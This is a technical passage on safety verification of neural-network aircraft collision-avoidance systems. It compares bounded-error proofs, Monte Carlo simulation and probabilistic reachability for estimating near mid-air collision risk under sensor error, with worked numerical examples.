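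Julian and colleagues simulated the prototype networks with sensor noise in every encounter, so the NMAC rates do not show how much of the risk came from the noise.

### An upper bound on the probability of an NMAC

Probabilistic reachability combines the coverage of a proof with the probabilities of a simulation. Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, a thesis defence, presents a version for networks that give vertical advisories. It uses the same cells as the VerticalCAS proof, but calculates an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC from each cell:

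P(c, a) = Σ T(c′ | c, a) · max P(c′, a′)

Here P(c, a) is the bound for cell c under advisory a, and T is the probability of moving to cell c′ in the next step. The sum runs over all next cells, and the maximum over every advisory a′ that the network could give somewhere in c′. The calculation starts from the NMAC cells, which have a probability of 1, and works backwards. It resembles the rule that builds the ACAS X tables, except that it assumes the worst advisory the network could give in each cell instead of choosing the best.

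Take an invented example in which advisory a leads to one of two cells:

| Next cell | Probability of reaching it | Possible advisories and their NMAC bounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | descend: 0.1% |
| Second | 10% | descend: 1%; clear of conflict: 30% |

The bound is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309, or about 3.1%. The calculation uses 30% for the second cell, even if the network gives "clear of conflict" only in a small corner of it. Splitting that cell could lower the bound, which is why Katz's method splits cells during the calculation.

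The calculation gives a separate bound for each combination of relative altitude and tau. It includes uncertainty in how the aircraft move but not measurement error, because the network receives the exact state, as in the VerticalCAS proof.

An analyst could account for measurement error by enlarging the cell for the network, as in the bounded-error proof. Suppose an error could then produce "clear of conflict" in the first cell, where that advisory has an NMAC bound of 5%. The overall bound would rise from 3.1% to 7.5%, because the calculation assumes that the harmful error always occurs. If the analyst knew that the error occurred only 5% of the time, the bound would be about 3.3%. This lower bound requires a probability for the error, and the calculation also has to track any errors that last from one second to the next.

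### From acceptable risk to a sensor requirement

The calculation also works in reverse, to find out how accurate a sensor needs to be. In the example, let p be the probability that an error produces "clear of conflict" in the first cell. To keep the overall bound at or below 3.5%:

0.9 × (0.001 + 0.049p) + 0.03 ≤ 0.035

This gives p ≤ 0.093, so the sensor may cause that mistake up to about 9% of the time. In a cell where no likely error would change the advisory, the requirement could be much looser.

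Katz applies this idea to perception systems, such as cameras with neural networks that locate other aircraft. An error model replaces the perception system. For a true state s, it draws an error ε from a distribution that can depend on s, and the controller receives s + ε. A risk function scores how dangerous each error is in each state. Engineers can use these scores to penalise dangerous errors more heavily in training, or to collect more training data for the states where errors are most dangerous.

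Katz lists as work in progress a related method for finding the error models that keep the whole loop safe. An illustration with two error parameters shows the estimated safe region after 100, 500 and 2,000 simulated runs. It does not give accuracy limits for ADS-B, transponders or radar. Deriving such limits for ACAS Xu would require a risk calculation for its own tables and trackers.

### Three kinds of evidence on one encounter

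The risk of an NMAC can depend on how long each sensor error lasts, even when the probability of each advisory stays the same. In the head-on encounter from the HorizontalCAS example, the aircraft are 7,700 ft apart and 20 seconds from meeting. Suppose sensor error makes "strong left" and "strong right" equally likely. If a new error occurs every second, the ownship's sideways movement has a standard deviation of about 630 ft, and the probability of an NMAC is roughly 57%. If one error lasts for the whole encounter, the ownship turns steadily in one direction, the aircraft stay at least about 2,300 ft apart, and no NMAC occurs.

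| | Bounded-error proof | Monte Carlo simulation | Probabilistic reachability with measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | the largest possible error | the probability of each error and how long errors last | the same, with a probability for each advisory in each cell |
| New error every second | cannot rule out an NMAC | about 57% | a bound of at least 57% |
| One lasting error | cannot rule out an NMAC | 0% | close to 0%, if it keeps track of the error |
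| What it can miss | errors above the limit | rare sequences, and errors outside the model | errors outside the model |

The proof gives the same result in both cases because it allows either turn at each second. If Katz's calculation without measurement error were extended to turns, it would include only the advisories that exact measurements could produce, so it would leave out the risk from alternating turns.

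Simulation can miss a danger that depends on a rare sequence, whereas a proof would still include that sequence. If only strict alternation between left and right caused an NMAC, the probability would be 2/2²⁰, or about 2 in a million. A simulation with 100,000 runs would have an 83% chance of finding no NMAC.

### Dependence on the error model

A simulation's results are only as good as its error model. For example, Stroeve's study of TCAS II and ACAS Xa draws a new bearing error for each measurement, although real bearing errors tend to persist, so the study may underestimate the effect of poor bearings. This probably matters less for TCAS II and ACAS Xa, which only advise climbs and descents, than it would for a system that advises turns.

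Proofs and simulations both rely on a model of sensor error, but a proof requires fewer assumptions. A proof for errors of up to 5% assumes only that no larger error occurs, although sensor standards do not guarantee this. A simulation also requires assumptions about how likely each error is and how long it lasts. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the simulation's estimate can be wrong even when every individual error is small.

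Simulation has another weakness when developers use it to improve the system they are testing. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning in which the ACAS X developers repeatedly simulated the system and adjusted its logic. A system tuned this way may perform better under the developers' error model than under others. Stroeve therefore argues that the simulations used for approval should include models of sensor error and pilot behaviour that were not used in design. The NLR simulations cover normal sensor error, and Stroeve notes that a complete safety assessment must also include equipment faults and extreme weather.
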